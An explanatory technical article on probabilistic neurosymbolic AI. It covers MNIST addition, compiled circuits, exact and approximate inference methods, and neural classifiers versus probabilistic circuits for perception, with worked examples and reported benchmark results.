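# Combining neural networks, probabilistic circuits and logical rules: effects on accuracy and generalisation

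## How neural networks, circuits and rules form one probability model

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules. One family of these systems uses probability to combine them. A neural network takes in raw data, such as a photograph, and outputs probabilities for what the data might show. Written rules link those possibilities to the answer the user wants. A further calculation, often arranged as a circuit of additions and multiplications, uses these probabilities and rules to compute a probability for each possible answer. Researchers have tried this approach on adding handwritten digits, solving Sudoku puzzles from images, working out family relations from short texts and answering questions about pictures.

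People already know how addition works and what makes a Sudoku board legal, so it seems wasteful to make a network rediscover these rules from thousands of examples. Only experiments can show whether supplying the rules gives better results, both on data like the training data and on data unlike it. The comparison is harder than it looks because a system with rules usually differs from a plain network in other ways too.

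### Concepts, rules and possible worlds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training changes those parameters until the function's outputs match the examples. A network that picks one category from a fixed list is called a classifier. It computes a score for each category, and a final step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The final values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019). For a smudged image, a digit classifier might assign 0.5 to "1", 0.3 to "2" and 0.2 to "0".

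The digit here is a *concept*, an intermediate symbol that the network predicts from raw input on the way to an answer. *Rules* are logical statements that a person supplies to link concepts to answers or to forbid certain combinations. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) uses a burglar alarm as its example. One network detects burglars from a video feed, another detects earthquakes from a seismic sensor, and the rule is that the alarm should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. "Burglary" and "earthquake" are *neural predicates*, logical symbols whose probabilities come from a network's output.

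Suppose the networks give a burglary probability 0.1 and an earthquake probability 0.2. It is tempting to add the two and report 0.3 for the alarm. That is wrong, because it counts the case of a burglary during an earthquake twice. The safe procedure is to list the *possible worlds*, where a possible world is one complete assignment of values to all the concepts. There are four:

- burglary and earthquake, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
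- burglary only, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- earthquake only, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- neither, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The alarm follows from the rule in three of these worlds, and their probabilities add up to 0.28. Every system in this family computes, or approximates, a sum of this sort:

P(answer | input) = the sum of P(world | input) over all worlds that entail the answer

A world entails an answer when the answer follows from that world and the rules. *Weighted model counting* adds up the probabilities of all the worlds in which a logical formula holds.

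*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a world as the product of the network's outputs for the separate concepts. The product is correct only if the concepts are independent of one another given the input. This *independence assumption* is very common but optional. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists several neurosymbolic models that let concepts depend on each other directly, and counts the belief that concepts must be independent as one of the field's misconceptions.

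### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test task, *MNIST addition*. The system receives two images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and must output the sum of the digits. The training data include the correct sum for each pair but no labels for the individual digits.

A version with only the digits 0, 1 and 2 is small enough to work by hand. Say the network outputs (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for image one, meaning probability 0.2 for a 0, 0.5 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 2, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for image two. There are nine possible worlds, and under the independence assumption the probability of each is a product of two numbers:

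| | Image two is 0 (0.6) | Image two is 1 (0.3) | Image two is 2 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image one is 0 (0.2)** | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Image one is 1 (0.5)** | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Image one is 2 (0.3)** | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The sum is 2 in three worlds: a 0 and a 2, two 1s, or a 2 and a 0. So P(sum = 2) = 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.35. The same procedure gives 0.12 for a sum of 0, 0.36 for 1, 0.14 for 3 and 0.03 for 4. The system's best answer is therefore 1, which is only 0.01 more probable than 2.

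Now suppose the training label for this pair is 2. The worlds where the digits sum to 2 have a total probability of 0.35, and the one where image one is a 2 accounts for 0.18 of it. Given the label, the probability that image one shows a 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.35, or about 0.51, even though the network's first choice for that image was a 1. Because the rule connects the sum to the digits, a label on the sum carries information about the digits. *Learning from final answers*, which means training the network with labels for the answer only, depends on this effect. A network trained this way may assign the wrong meanings to concepts and still get the right answers on the training data, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*.

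The table also works for rules that only forbid something, without defining an answer. If the two images are neighbouring cells in a row of a Sudoku puzzle, for example, their digits must differ. The worlds on the diagonal of the table break this rule and have a total probability of 0.30, so the network's outputs satisfy it with probability 0.70. The negative logarithm of 0.70, about 0.36, is the *semantic loss*, a penalty that falls to zero as the probability of satisfying the rule approaches 1. Derkinderen and colleagues treat the difference between definitions and constraints as one of the basic divisions in the field. When a rule defines the answer, the system computes the answer from the concepts, so the two cannot disagree. A network trained with a constraint only as a penalty learns to follow it but can still violate it.

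### The same task without the rule

A purely neural model takes both images and directly outputs a probability for each possible sum, without using the table. There are five possible sums in the small version and 19 in the full one, where they run from 0 to 18. The model does not output the individual digits, and it is not given the fact that 0 and 2 have the same sum as 1 and 1. It must learn from examples which of the 100 digit pairs share a sum, and it may well succeed if it has enough examples.

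In the 2018 experiments, the plain network learned much more slowly than DeepProbLog, the system with the rule, and ended up less accurate. For a fairer comparison, Manhaeve and colleagues also tested a network that applied the same image-processing layers to each image separately before combining the results. It learned faster and did better than the first network, but still did worse than DeepProbLog. Some of the original gap therefore came from knowing that the input consists of two pictures of the same sort of thing, which is knowledge about layout rather than addition.

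More recent scores on the task are higher. In *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a network trained only on sums classifies about 97% of individual digits correctly. The full system gets 94.2% of single-digit sums right, compared with 92.2% for DeepProbLog with the same network, batch size and number of training passes. At 97% accuracy per digit, both digits would be correct about 94% of the time, so nearly all the remaining errors probably come from misread digits. Both systems use the addition rule, so the comparison doesn't measure what the rule contributes.

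### Two jobs for circuits

Listing every world is practical when there are nine, but not when there are as many as a real problem can have. The usual solution is to use circuits, which do two different jobs in these systems. Papers describe both jobs in similar words, so readers can easily attribute the results of one to the other.

One use of a circuit is to evaluate the rules. The statement "the sum is 2" stands for the logical formula "image one is 0 and image two is 2, or both are 1, or image one is 2 and image two is 0". *NeSyA* (2024) describes how to turn such a formula into arithmetic by replacing every "and" with a multiplication and every "or" with an addition. With the network's six numbers as inputs, the result is 0.35. The replacement is valid here because no two branches of the formula can be true at once. In the burglar alarm example, it would wrongly give 0.3, because a burglary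 and an earthquake can happen together. That formula must first be rewritten as "burglary, or no burglary and an earthquake", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. *Knowledge compilation* automatically translates a formula into a circuit on which weighted model counting takes a single pass. The translation can require a lot of computation, since exact counting belongs to a class of problems (#P-hard) for which nobody knows a generally fast method. The resulting circuit represents only the rule and contains nothing learned from data.

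The other job is modelling the distribution of the data, and the term *probabilistic circuit* properly applies to circuits that do this. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) defines one as a graph with three types of node: leaves, which are simple distributions over single variables or small groups of variables; products, which combine distributions; and weighted sums, which mix alternatives. A computer evaluates the graph from the leaves up. If the graph's structure meets certain conditions, the computer can answer many questions about the distribution exactly, in time proportional to the graph's size.

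A small example shows how a circuit can classify an image even when a pixel is missing. Each image has only two pixels, one in the centre and one at the side, and shows a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The centre pixel is dark in 10% of zeros and 90% of ones, and the side pixel is dark in 80% of zeros and 20% of ones. Within each digit, the two pixels are independent. The circuit is a weighted sum of two products, one for each digit. If both pixels are dark, the branch for 0 gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the branch for 1 gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the image is a 1 with probability 0.09 / 0.13, or about 0.69. If the centre pixel is dark but the side pixel is missing, the computer replaces the side pixel's probability with 1 in each branch, because the probabilities of its two values add up to 1. The branches become 0.05 and 0.45, and the probability of a 1 is 0.9. Summing a variable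 out of a distribution like this is called *marginalisation*.

An ordinary classifier has no equivalent step. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) explains that a classifier learns the probability of a label given the complete input. That is not enough to work out the probability of one part of the input given another, which requires a joint model of inputs and labels. Neural networks can also represent joint distributions, but computing exact answers from them is generally infeasible. Peharz presents probabilistic circuits as a way to represent a joint distribution and still compute exact answers. The circuit also gives the probability of the image itself (0.13 with both pixels dark), so a system can detect unusual inputs.

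Some designs combine a probabilistic circuit with a logical one. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) multiplies a probabilistic circuit over the output labels by a second circuit that is zero wherever the labels break a rule, then rescales the product to sum to 1. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes this pairing as a general method that compiles the rule into a logical circuit, turns the network's output into a probabilistic circuit, multiplies the two and sums the result.

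### Two ways for test data to differ

Researchers usually test a trained system on new examples from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-distribution data* come from a different distribution, which can differ in structure or appearance.

A *structural shift* changes how familiar elements combine or how many of them there are. In their 2018 paper, Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums of single digits and then, after a small change to the program, tested it on sums of three-digit numbers. It performed well, though its accuracy was somewhat lower because errors compound over more digits. The plain network could not handle numbers of varying length. A correct rule for addition holds for numbers of any length, so one would expect rules to help with this kind of shift, but they do not improve the reading of digits. *Casper* (2026) includes a yardstick for sums of many digits: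 if a network reads each digit with 99.5% accuracy, it reads all of *n* digits correctly with probability 0.995 to the power *n*, which is 99% for two digits, about 73% for 64 and below 1% for 1,024.

A *perceptual shift* changes how the elements look, for example through missing pixels or noise, but leaves the digits and their sums unchanged. The addition rule still holds, but it offers little protection because it combines inaccurate digit probabilities in the same way as accurate ones. A probabilistic circuit that models the pixels might help, for the reason given in the two-pixel example.

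### The languages

DeepProbLog introduced the neural predicate in 2018. It extends ProbLog, a probabilistic relative of the logic programming language Prolog, and compiles each query into a circuit. NeurASP (2020) kept the neural predicate but dropped the circuits. Its rules form an answer set program, and a solver lists every consistent solution. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, get 100 solutions for a pair of digits and add up the probabilities of those with the right sum. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, describe Scallop (2021) as an attempt to scale up DeepProbLog by replacing Prolog with Datalog, a logic language from database research, and by relaxing the exact probabilities, for instance by keeping only the few most probable proofs of an answer. SLASH (2021) uses NeurASP's solver but allows a predicate to consist of a network, a probabilistic circuit, or a network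 that feeds a circuit. Skryagin, Stammer and colleagues (2021), in *SLASH*, made this change because they objected that the earlier languages offer only the probability of a concept given the data. SLASH therefore uses circuits to model data and a solver to apply rules, while DeepProbLog uses circuits for the rules and a plain classifier for the data. A later version, by Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, discards improbable solutions to save time.

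Recent papers still use the older languages DeepProbLog and Scallop. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compare them with DomiKnowS, a Python framework that mostly treats rules as constraints, and *Casper* includes both among its seven baselines. Much of the newer work is on the underlying computation. DeepLog, from the group behind DeepProbLog, is a common engine that can emulate many of these languages and runs their circuits on graphics processors. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, report that a single-digit addition query takes DeepProbLog about six thousandths of a second on an ordinary processor and DeepLog less than a millionth of a second on a graphics processor. *XLOG* (2026) and Lobster, a system in the style of Scallop, also move the logic onto graphics processors. DPNL instead searches through partial assignments, so it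 can accept or reject whole groups of worlds without listing them.

### What the rules are supposed to buy

All of these languages are based on the hypothesis that rules reduce what the network must learn. For example, a network that is given the addition rule has to learn to tell ten digits apart, but not how the hundred pairs of digits map to sums. Marra and colleagues, reporting on a workshop held in October 2026, eight years after DeepProbLog, still describe this as a hypothesis. If it is right, they expect smaller models that need less training data, are more accurate and generalise better.

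Li and colleagues (2023) trained two systems to play a simplified Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid. A purely neural player needed 50,000 practice games to reach a success rate of 84.9%, while a player that combined a neural network with path-finding rules in Scallop reached 99.4% after 50 games. However, the neural player received the whole screen, while the network in the Scallop version received one grid cell at a time and only had to name what was in it. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the thousandfold reduction in practice games came from the rules and how much came from dividing the screen into cells beforehand.

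The Sudoku experiment that Yang and colleagues ran for NeurASP is smaller, but it isolates the effect of the rules by keeping the network fixed. After training on 15 boards, the network alone read 15% of test boards without error. Adding the three Sudoku constraints raised this to 49%, and also requiring that the board have a solution raised it to 71%. After training on 25 boards, the network read every board correctly by itself, so the rules could not improve its accuracy. The rules of both games are also known and exact, and Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a system worse.

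## Writing the rules and computing with them

Anyone who builds such a system starts by writing a short program. For MNIST addition, Skryagin and colleagues name the two images, declare that each shows one of ten digits, and define the sum in one line: images A and B add up to N if A shows N1, B shows N2 and N = N1 + N2. Their Sudoku program uses three lines of code to forbid repeated digits in rows, columns and blocks.

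Each of these lines contains variables, so it covers many cases at once. *Grounding* replaces the variables with every value they can take. Dierckx (2026), in *Rule Induction and Approximate Symbolic Guidance in Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, notes that even systems with richer logics often ground their rules into propositional logic, where every statement is either true or false, so that they can train a network with them. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, grounding turns Sudoku's three lines into 810 conditions, each requiring two particular cells to differ.

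How a rule is written affects how much computation it requires. Adding two four-digit numbers involves eight images and therefore 100 million possible worlds, and a rule about the whole sum ties all eight digits together. A rule can instead describe addition column by column, as people do it, if it includes an extra symbol for the carry. Each column then has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and the results pass from one column to the next. Both rules define the same sums, but the computation for the column-by-column rule grows only in proportion to the number of columns.

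### From a rule to a number

Suppose a network looks at a traffic light and the rule is that, if the light is switched on, exactly one of red and green is lit. Call "red" X1, "green" X2 and "switched on" X3, so that the rule reads "X3 implies exactly one of X1, X2". The network outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. An implication holds automatically when its first part is false, so there are two ways to satisfy the rule: the light is off, or it is on and shows one colour. The circuit computes the total from the leaves up:

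- red without green, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- green without red, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- exactly one colour, 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44
- switched on with exactly one colour, 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22
- either that or switched off, 0.22 + 0.5 = 0.72

The circuit and its numbers come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), but the traffic light does not. In the caption of the paper's figure, the arrow points the other way, and that formula would give 0.78.

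Multiplying for "and" and adding for "or" is valid only if the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. *Decomposability* means that the parts multiplied at a product node share no concepts. Without it, "red, and also red or green" would get 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.552, although it means the same as "red" and should get 0.6. *Determinism* means that no two parts added at a sum node can be true in the same world. We got 0.3 instead of 0.28 when we added the burglary and earthquake probabilities because both events can happen in the same world.

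*Smoothness* means that all the parts added at a sum node contain the same concepts. In the traffic light circuit, the "switched off" branch contains neither colour, so a compiler multiplies it by "red or not red" and "green or not green". With probabilities, these factors equal 0.6 + 0.4 and 0.8 + 0.2, so they don't change the result. They matter when we set every leaf to 1 to count the worlds that satisfy the rule. The smooth circuit correctly gives 6, but without the extra factors it would give 3, because the "switched off" branch would count as one world instead of four.

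In a circuit with all three properties, the value at each node is the exact weighted count for the part of the formula below it. Weighted model counting therefore takes one upward pass, and its running time is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit.

A second pass, from the root down, gives the *gradient*, the rate at which the result changes when each input changes slightly. Here the rates are −0.3 for "red", −0.1 for "green" and −0.56 for "switched on". Training uses these rates to adjust the network. To make the rule more probable, it would lower the probability of "switched on" most strongly.

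### What the circuit costs

A compiler can build the circuit by searching. It sets one concept to true, simplifies the formula and continues with what is left, then returns and tries false. The record of this search, with repeated sub-problems stored only once, becomes the circuit. Other compilers build a small circuit for each condition and multiply these circuits together. Either way, the system can reuse the circuit throughout training, because the network's probabilities change at every step but the rule doesn't. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) therefore describes the initial computation as worthwhile when the circuit is evaluated many times.

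Compiling a formula into a circuit is sometimes impractical. Exact counting is #P-hard, and although evaluation is quick relative to the size of the circuit, the circuit can grow exponentially with the formula. In the experiments of Maene and colleagues, the addition circuit has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Multiplying two circuits can produce one as large as the product of their sizes, so combining many conditions can make the circuit very large. A full-size Sudoku board can be filled in 9⁸¹ ways, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are legal. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that no existing exact compiler can produce a manageable circuit for it in reasonable time.

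### Staying exact

If the circuit fits in memory, better software may be enough to speed it up. Graphics processors are fast when they apply one operation to long rows of numbers, but a compiled rule is an irregular web of nodes, which standard software evaluates one at a time. Maene and colleagues timed a circuit of about 1.1 million nodes for a path-finding task on maps from the game Warcraft. One pass up and down the circuit for a batch of 128 examples took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 18.9 seconds on a graphics processor. KLay sorts the nodes into layers, merges duplicates and computes each layer at once, which cut the time to 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 2.8 milliseconds the neural network needed.

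KLay also weakens the case for approximating to save time. On sums of two-digit numbers, one pass through the training data took Scallop 601 seconds, even though it kept only the three most probable proofs of each answer. KLay did the exact calculation in 2.1 seconds on a CPU and 1.25 seconds on a GPU. Before researchers approximate for speed, it therefore makes sense to check whether the exact calculation is slow because of the problem itself or only because of its implementation.

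*XLOG* moves the compilation onto the graphics processor too, and adds a check that the circuit is logically equivalent to the formula it came from. The check is sensible because a compiler error could otherwise change the rule unnoticed.

Faster evaluation only helps if the circuit can be built. DPNL, a search method by Valentin and colleagues, does not need a circuit. At each step, a procedure called an oracle checks whether every way of completing a partial assignment gives the answer, no way does, or the result is still undecided. The search continues only in the undecided cases. For Sudoku, the oracle rejects a partly filled board as soon as a digit repeats, whatever the remaining cells contain. An oracle can be an ordinary program, run until it needs a value that the search has not yet set, so the author of the rules does not have to write them as a logical formula.

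### Stopping early

ApproxDPNL runs the same search but can stop at any time and still give guaranteed limits on the exact probability. In the traffic light example, the limits start at 0 and 1. If the light is off, the rule holds, so the lower limit rises to 0.5. If the light is on with both colours lit, the rule fails. This case has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the upper limit falls to 0.76. If only red is lit, the rule holds, which adds 0.06 to the lower limit. Stopping here would give the interval from 0.56 to 0.76. Its midpoint, 0.66, is at most 0.10 from the exact probability, and the actual error is 0.06.

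Valentin and colleagues compared several methods on sums of two numbers with two to eight digits each. The table gives accuracy on the sums and, in brackets, the average reasoning time per example during training.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% (0.03 s) | 87.4% (0.48 s) | 83.2% (6.1 s) | out of time |
| ApproxDPNL with a time limit | 91.2% (0.006 s) | 86.4% (0.03 s) | 82.7% (0.27 s) | 72.3% (1.9 s) |
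| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0% (0.48 s) | out of time | out of time | out of time |
| Scallop, best proofs only | 82.6% (0.02 s) | 75.2% (0.95 s) | out of time | out of time |
| A-NeSI, learned approximation | 89.5% (0.02 s) | 77.1% (0.02 s) | 65.8% (0.03 s) | 70.2% (0.03 s) |

With up to four digits, early stopping lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and is up to 23 times faster. The result for eight digits is much less reliable, with a standard deviation of about 26 points between runs. The timeouts also depend on how each system represents addition, and a rule with carries could greatly reduce the computation needed for the same sums.

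Guaranteed limits are only useful for training if they are tight enough. Valentin and colleagues varied the time allowed per example on a task where the system decides whether a four-by-four grid of digit images is a valid Sudoku. With 0.05 seconds it was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with 0.07 seconds and 88.0% with 0.08 seconds, and more time added little. Accuracy also drops sharply on the addition task, and the drop comes at a smaller permitted error as the numbers get longer. A small cut in computation can therefore cause a large loss of accuracy, and a system given too little computation can look as if its rules were useless.

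### A good estimate with a bad gradient

Training follows the gradient, which can point the wrong way even when the estimated probability is close to the true one. In *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025) show this with a small formula: if X1 then X3, and at least one of X2 and X3. X1, X2 and X3 have probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65, and the formula holds with probability 0.65175. A compiler that stops just before the last branch of its search gets 0.6485, only half a percent too low. But its gradient for X1 is +0.15 instead of −0.175, so training would raise the probability of X1 when it should lower it.

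The error comes from the one world the compiler missed, in which X1 and X2 are false and X3 is true. This world has a probability of only 0.00325 because X1 is almost certainly true. But it becomes more probable as the probability of X1 falls, so leaving it out of the calculation removes the main reason to lower the probability of X1.

As a remedy, Dierckx and colleagues propose LUBAC, which builds a second circuit from the worlds that the search found to violate the formula. Subtracting their total from 1 gives an upper bound of 0.6535, with a gradient of −0.35. The average of the two gradients is −0.1, which has the right sign. They also prove that limits on the true gradient can be computed from the two circuits. In this example the limits are −0.35 and 0.15, so they do not determine the gradient's sign.

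Tests of LUBAC gave mixed results. The researchers tried to recover the parameters of Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and allowed 50 seconds to compile each query. On a network called *pigs*, LUBAC had an average error of 0.003, while the lower bound alone had 0.020 and the upper bound alone 0.024. On *munin*, the lower bound alone did better than LUBAC (0.036 and 0.066). Exact circuits had larger errors than LUBAC or the lower bound alone on both networks (0.044 on *pigs* and 0.096 on *munin*), because the researchers had to leave out every training query that would not compile within ten minutes. None of these tests included a neural network, and AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, lists tests in complete neurosymbolic systems as future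 work.

A cruder shortcut treats the separate conditions as independent and multiplies their probabilities. This goes further than the usual assumption that the concepts are independent. In the same example, the first condition has probability 0.6535 and the second 0.825, so the product is about 0.54, about 17% below the correct value. Its gradient for X1 is about −0.29, which still has the right sign. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* acknowledges that such shortcuts often work well in training even though their estimates can be arbitrarily bad, and getting the gradient's sign right may be part of the reason.

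The paper's method, APRICOT, keeps track of the concepts that conditions share. It stores each condition as a *tensor train*, a chain of small matrices that represents a huge table, then multiplies the chains and compresses the product before it grows too large. Across six tasks, its probability estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier approximations. It also improved learning, but only on tasks where the conditions interact closely, because the crude shortcut loses little accuracy when they hardly interact.

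### Sampling and learned approximation

Sampling is easier to set up than any of these methods. The computer draws complete worlds at random according to the network's probabilities, runs the rule on each and records how often it gets the answer. In the traffic light example, about 72% of draws would satisfy the rule. The rule can be any program and does not need to be compiled. But the right answer may rarely come up. An untrained network that gives every digit the same probability would hit the correct sum of two four-digit numbers at most once in 10,000 draws, and the other draws would carry very little information about the digits. Marra and colleagues describe two methods intended to get more information from each sample. EXAL samples and reweights explanations of the known answer, and IndeCateR reduces the random variation in the estimated gradient.

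Sampling is competitive with exact inference on small problems. Valentin and colleagues trained systems to identify plant species from the margin, shape and texture of leaves, a task with only 120 possible worlds. Exact DPNL reached 80.8% accuracy, and two sampling methods, ISED and REINFORCE, each reached 79.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Another sampling method, NASR, did no better than guessing. DeepProbLog reached only 43.3%, although it also computes exact probabilities. Exact methods should produce the same gradients for the same network, so this gap probably comes from training settings or software rather than the inference method.

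A-NeSI uses the rules to generate example inference problems and trains additional neural networks to estimate the results instead of calculating them. This makes it very fast on large problems. In the comparison on sums, its reasoning time stayed around 0.03 seconds from two digits to eight, while ApproxDPNL's rose to almost two seconds. However, its error has no guaranteed limit, and the extra networks must also be trained. Its 65.8% accuracy on four-digit numbers comes from a deliberately short training schedule. Its developers reported 92.6% after 100 passes through the data, so the comparison is a better measure of how quickly A-NeSI learns than of the accuracy it can reach.

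### Keeping only the likely solutions

Most of the worlds that fit an answer are wrong. For example, if two digits add up to 10, there are nine possible pairs, but only one of them is in the images. Scallop's *top-k* method keeps only the k most probable proofs. Skryagin and colleagues instead prune the network's individual predictions. For each concept, their method, SAME, keeps the most probable values until they account for 99% of the total probability, and drops the others before the solver starts. An untrained network assigns all ten digits about the same probability, so SAME drops almost nothing at first. As the network becomes more confident, the list shrinks towards a single digit.

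In 2023 they compared the two methods on sums of two, three and four single digits. To recognise the digits, they used either a neural classifier or a probabilistic circuit that models the image. The table shows how many digits each version classified correctly after training, and the average time for one pass through the training data for sums of four digits.

| Perception module and solutions kept | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Time, four digits |
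|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, all | 98.80% | 98.85% | 98.75% | 51 min 49 s |
| Neural, 10 best | 98.69% | 98.68% | 98.77% | 25 min 2 s |
| Neural, SAME | 98.56% | 98.82% | 98.71% | 1 min 35 s |
| Circuit, all | 95.29% | 95.26% | 95.11% | 52 min 22 s |
| Circuit, 10 best | 87.59% | 71.11% | 32.96% | 26 min 52 s |
| Circuit, SAME | 95.19% | 94.99% | 94.94% | 16 min 40 s |

When the circuit was the perception module, keeping only the ten best solutions reduced accuracy on four digits from 95.11% to 32.96%. The rule and the circuit were the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the lower figure could easily blame one of them. SAME lost almost no accuracy and was also faster.

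The damage starts early in training. There are 660 ways for four digits to add up to 17, and an untrained module has no basis for choosing among them, so the ten that are kept are close to a random selection. The correct solution is among those ten less than 2% of the time, and otherwise the module learns from ten wrong solutions. The problem doesn't arise for sums with ten or fewer solutions, but only 30 of the 10,000 combinations of four digits have such a sum.

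The same pruning did not harm neural classifiers. Skryagin and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns and so are well suited to recognising shapes from the start. They argue that such a network learns enough from the correct solutions that survive pruning to rank more of them in the top ten later, while a circuit learns wrong digits early and then reinforces its mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance with a neural classifier that lacks convolutional layers. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the circuit's accuracy fell by almost eight points even on sums of two digits. No such sum has more than ten solutions, so keeping the ten best should have removed nothing, and something else in the top-k version must also have lowered the circuit's accuracy.

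SAME speeds up as the network becomes more confident. With the neural classifier, the first pass through the four-digit data took 13 minutes 37 seconds, and later passes averaged 14 seconds. The circuit learned more slowly, so its later passes still took over 12 minutes. The 99% threshold isn't safe for every task. Skryagin and colleagues raised it to 99.9999% for Sudoku, probably because losses compound over 81 cells. Dropping the full 1% in every cell could leave as little as 44% of the total probability.

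Pruning too much can also harm a neural network. *EM-NeSy* (2026) alternates between estimating the concepts from the known answer and training the network on those estimates. It tolerated moderately inaccurate estimates, but when it kept only the most probable explanation, training on MNIST addition often got stuck in a poor solution.

SAME can be less accurate than top-k on harder problems. Skryagin and colleagues also tested it on questions about photographs, where the system must find an object that meets a chain of conditions. After training on 10,000 questions with two conditions, SAME scored 77.8% on new questions of the same length, slightly above Scallop's 76.5%. On questions with six conditions it scored 64.9%, while Scallop, which kept the ten best proofs, scored 77.0%. The longer questions had so many possible solutions that SLASH needed other shortcuts besides SAME. It added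 relations between objects five at a time and stopped once it had 100 solutions or 30 seconds had passed. Skryagin and colleagues suggest that weighted rules, which Scallop supports directly, would have guided the search better.

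## Choosing a neural classifier or a probabilistic circuit for perception

The rules require only a probability for each value of each concept, so the system's designer can choose the perception module separately. In SLASH, this module is called a *neural-probabilistic predicate* and can be a neural network, a probabilistic circuit or a network that feeds a circuit.

The choice determines which probabilities the module can compute. Another circuit models images with two pixels, which belong to class A or class B with equal probability. Pixel one is on in 90% of A images and 40% of B images, and pixel two is on in 90% of A images and 20% of B images. Within each class, the pixels are independent. If both pixels are on, the branch for A gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 and the branch for B gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. These are values of P(X, C), the joint probability of the image X and the class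 C. Adding and dividing such values gives the other probabilities. For example, the two values add up to 0.445, the overall probability of the image, so the image belongs to class A with probability 0.405 / 0.445, or about 0.91.

A neural classifier could also produce 0.91, but it outputs only P(C|X), the probability of the class given the image. A SLASH program uses plus and minus signs to specify which probability to compute. Plus marks a variable the module receives and minus marks one it must return, so (+X, −C) is the query for P(C|X). Skryagin and colleagues changed part of this notation in 2023, and two minus signs no longer mean what they did in 2021.

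| Probability | Notation in 2021 | Notation in 2023 | Value for class A, both pixels on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class given image | (+X, −C) | (+X, −C) | 0.91 |
| Image given class | (−X, +C) | (−X, +C) | 0.81 |
| Image and class together | (−X, −C) | (+X, +C) | 0.405 |
| Class alone | none | (−X, −C) | 0.5 |

### Summing out a missing pixel

Now suppose pixel one is on and the camera failed to record pixel two. The circuit sums out pixel two, which leaves 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B. The probability that the image belongs to class A is 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69.

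A simpler approach is to fill in the missing pixel as "off". The two branches then become 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 and 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the probability of A falls to 0.22 and the decision changes to B. Pixel two is usually on in class A, so filling it in as "off" adds strong evidence against A that nobody observed.

Marginalisation averages the answers for the two possible values of pixel two, weighting each answer by the probability of that value. Given that pixel one is on, pixel two is on with probability 0.68. The probability of A would be 0.91 if pixel two is on and 0.22 if it is off, so the weighted average is again 0.69. A black-and-white image with 392 missing pixels can be filled in 2³⁹² ways, and a circuit averages over all of them in a single pass. The result is right only if the circuit models the images well and the loss of a pixel carries no information about the class. If glare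 wiped out pixels more often in B images, for example, a missing pixel would itself be evidence for B.

### What the circuit costs on intact images

In 2021, Skryagin and colleagues compared the two kinds of module on MNIST addition. They trained each one on sums alone and then tested how well it classified single digits. Averaged over five runs, LeNet5, a small convolutional network, classified 98.74% correctly and the circuit 95.39%, so the circuit made more than three times as many errors. If errors on the two images are independent, the circuit would classify both digits correctly in about 91% of pairs, compared with 97.5% for the network. The addition rule can't make up for this difference, because it can't identify which digit the module misclassified. The gap was just as large in the 2023 experiments.

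Skryagin and colleagues suggest that the circuit does worse because it has to learn the full distribution of the images. A classifier can ignore the thickness of a stroke if that doesn't help to tell a 3 from an 8, but a circuit has to assign a probability to every pixel. They also note that the best circuit architecture for images is an open question. The gap of about three points comes from comparing one circuit with one network, so a better circuit might narrow it.

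### The missing-pixel experiment

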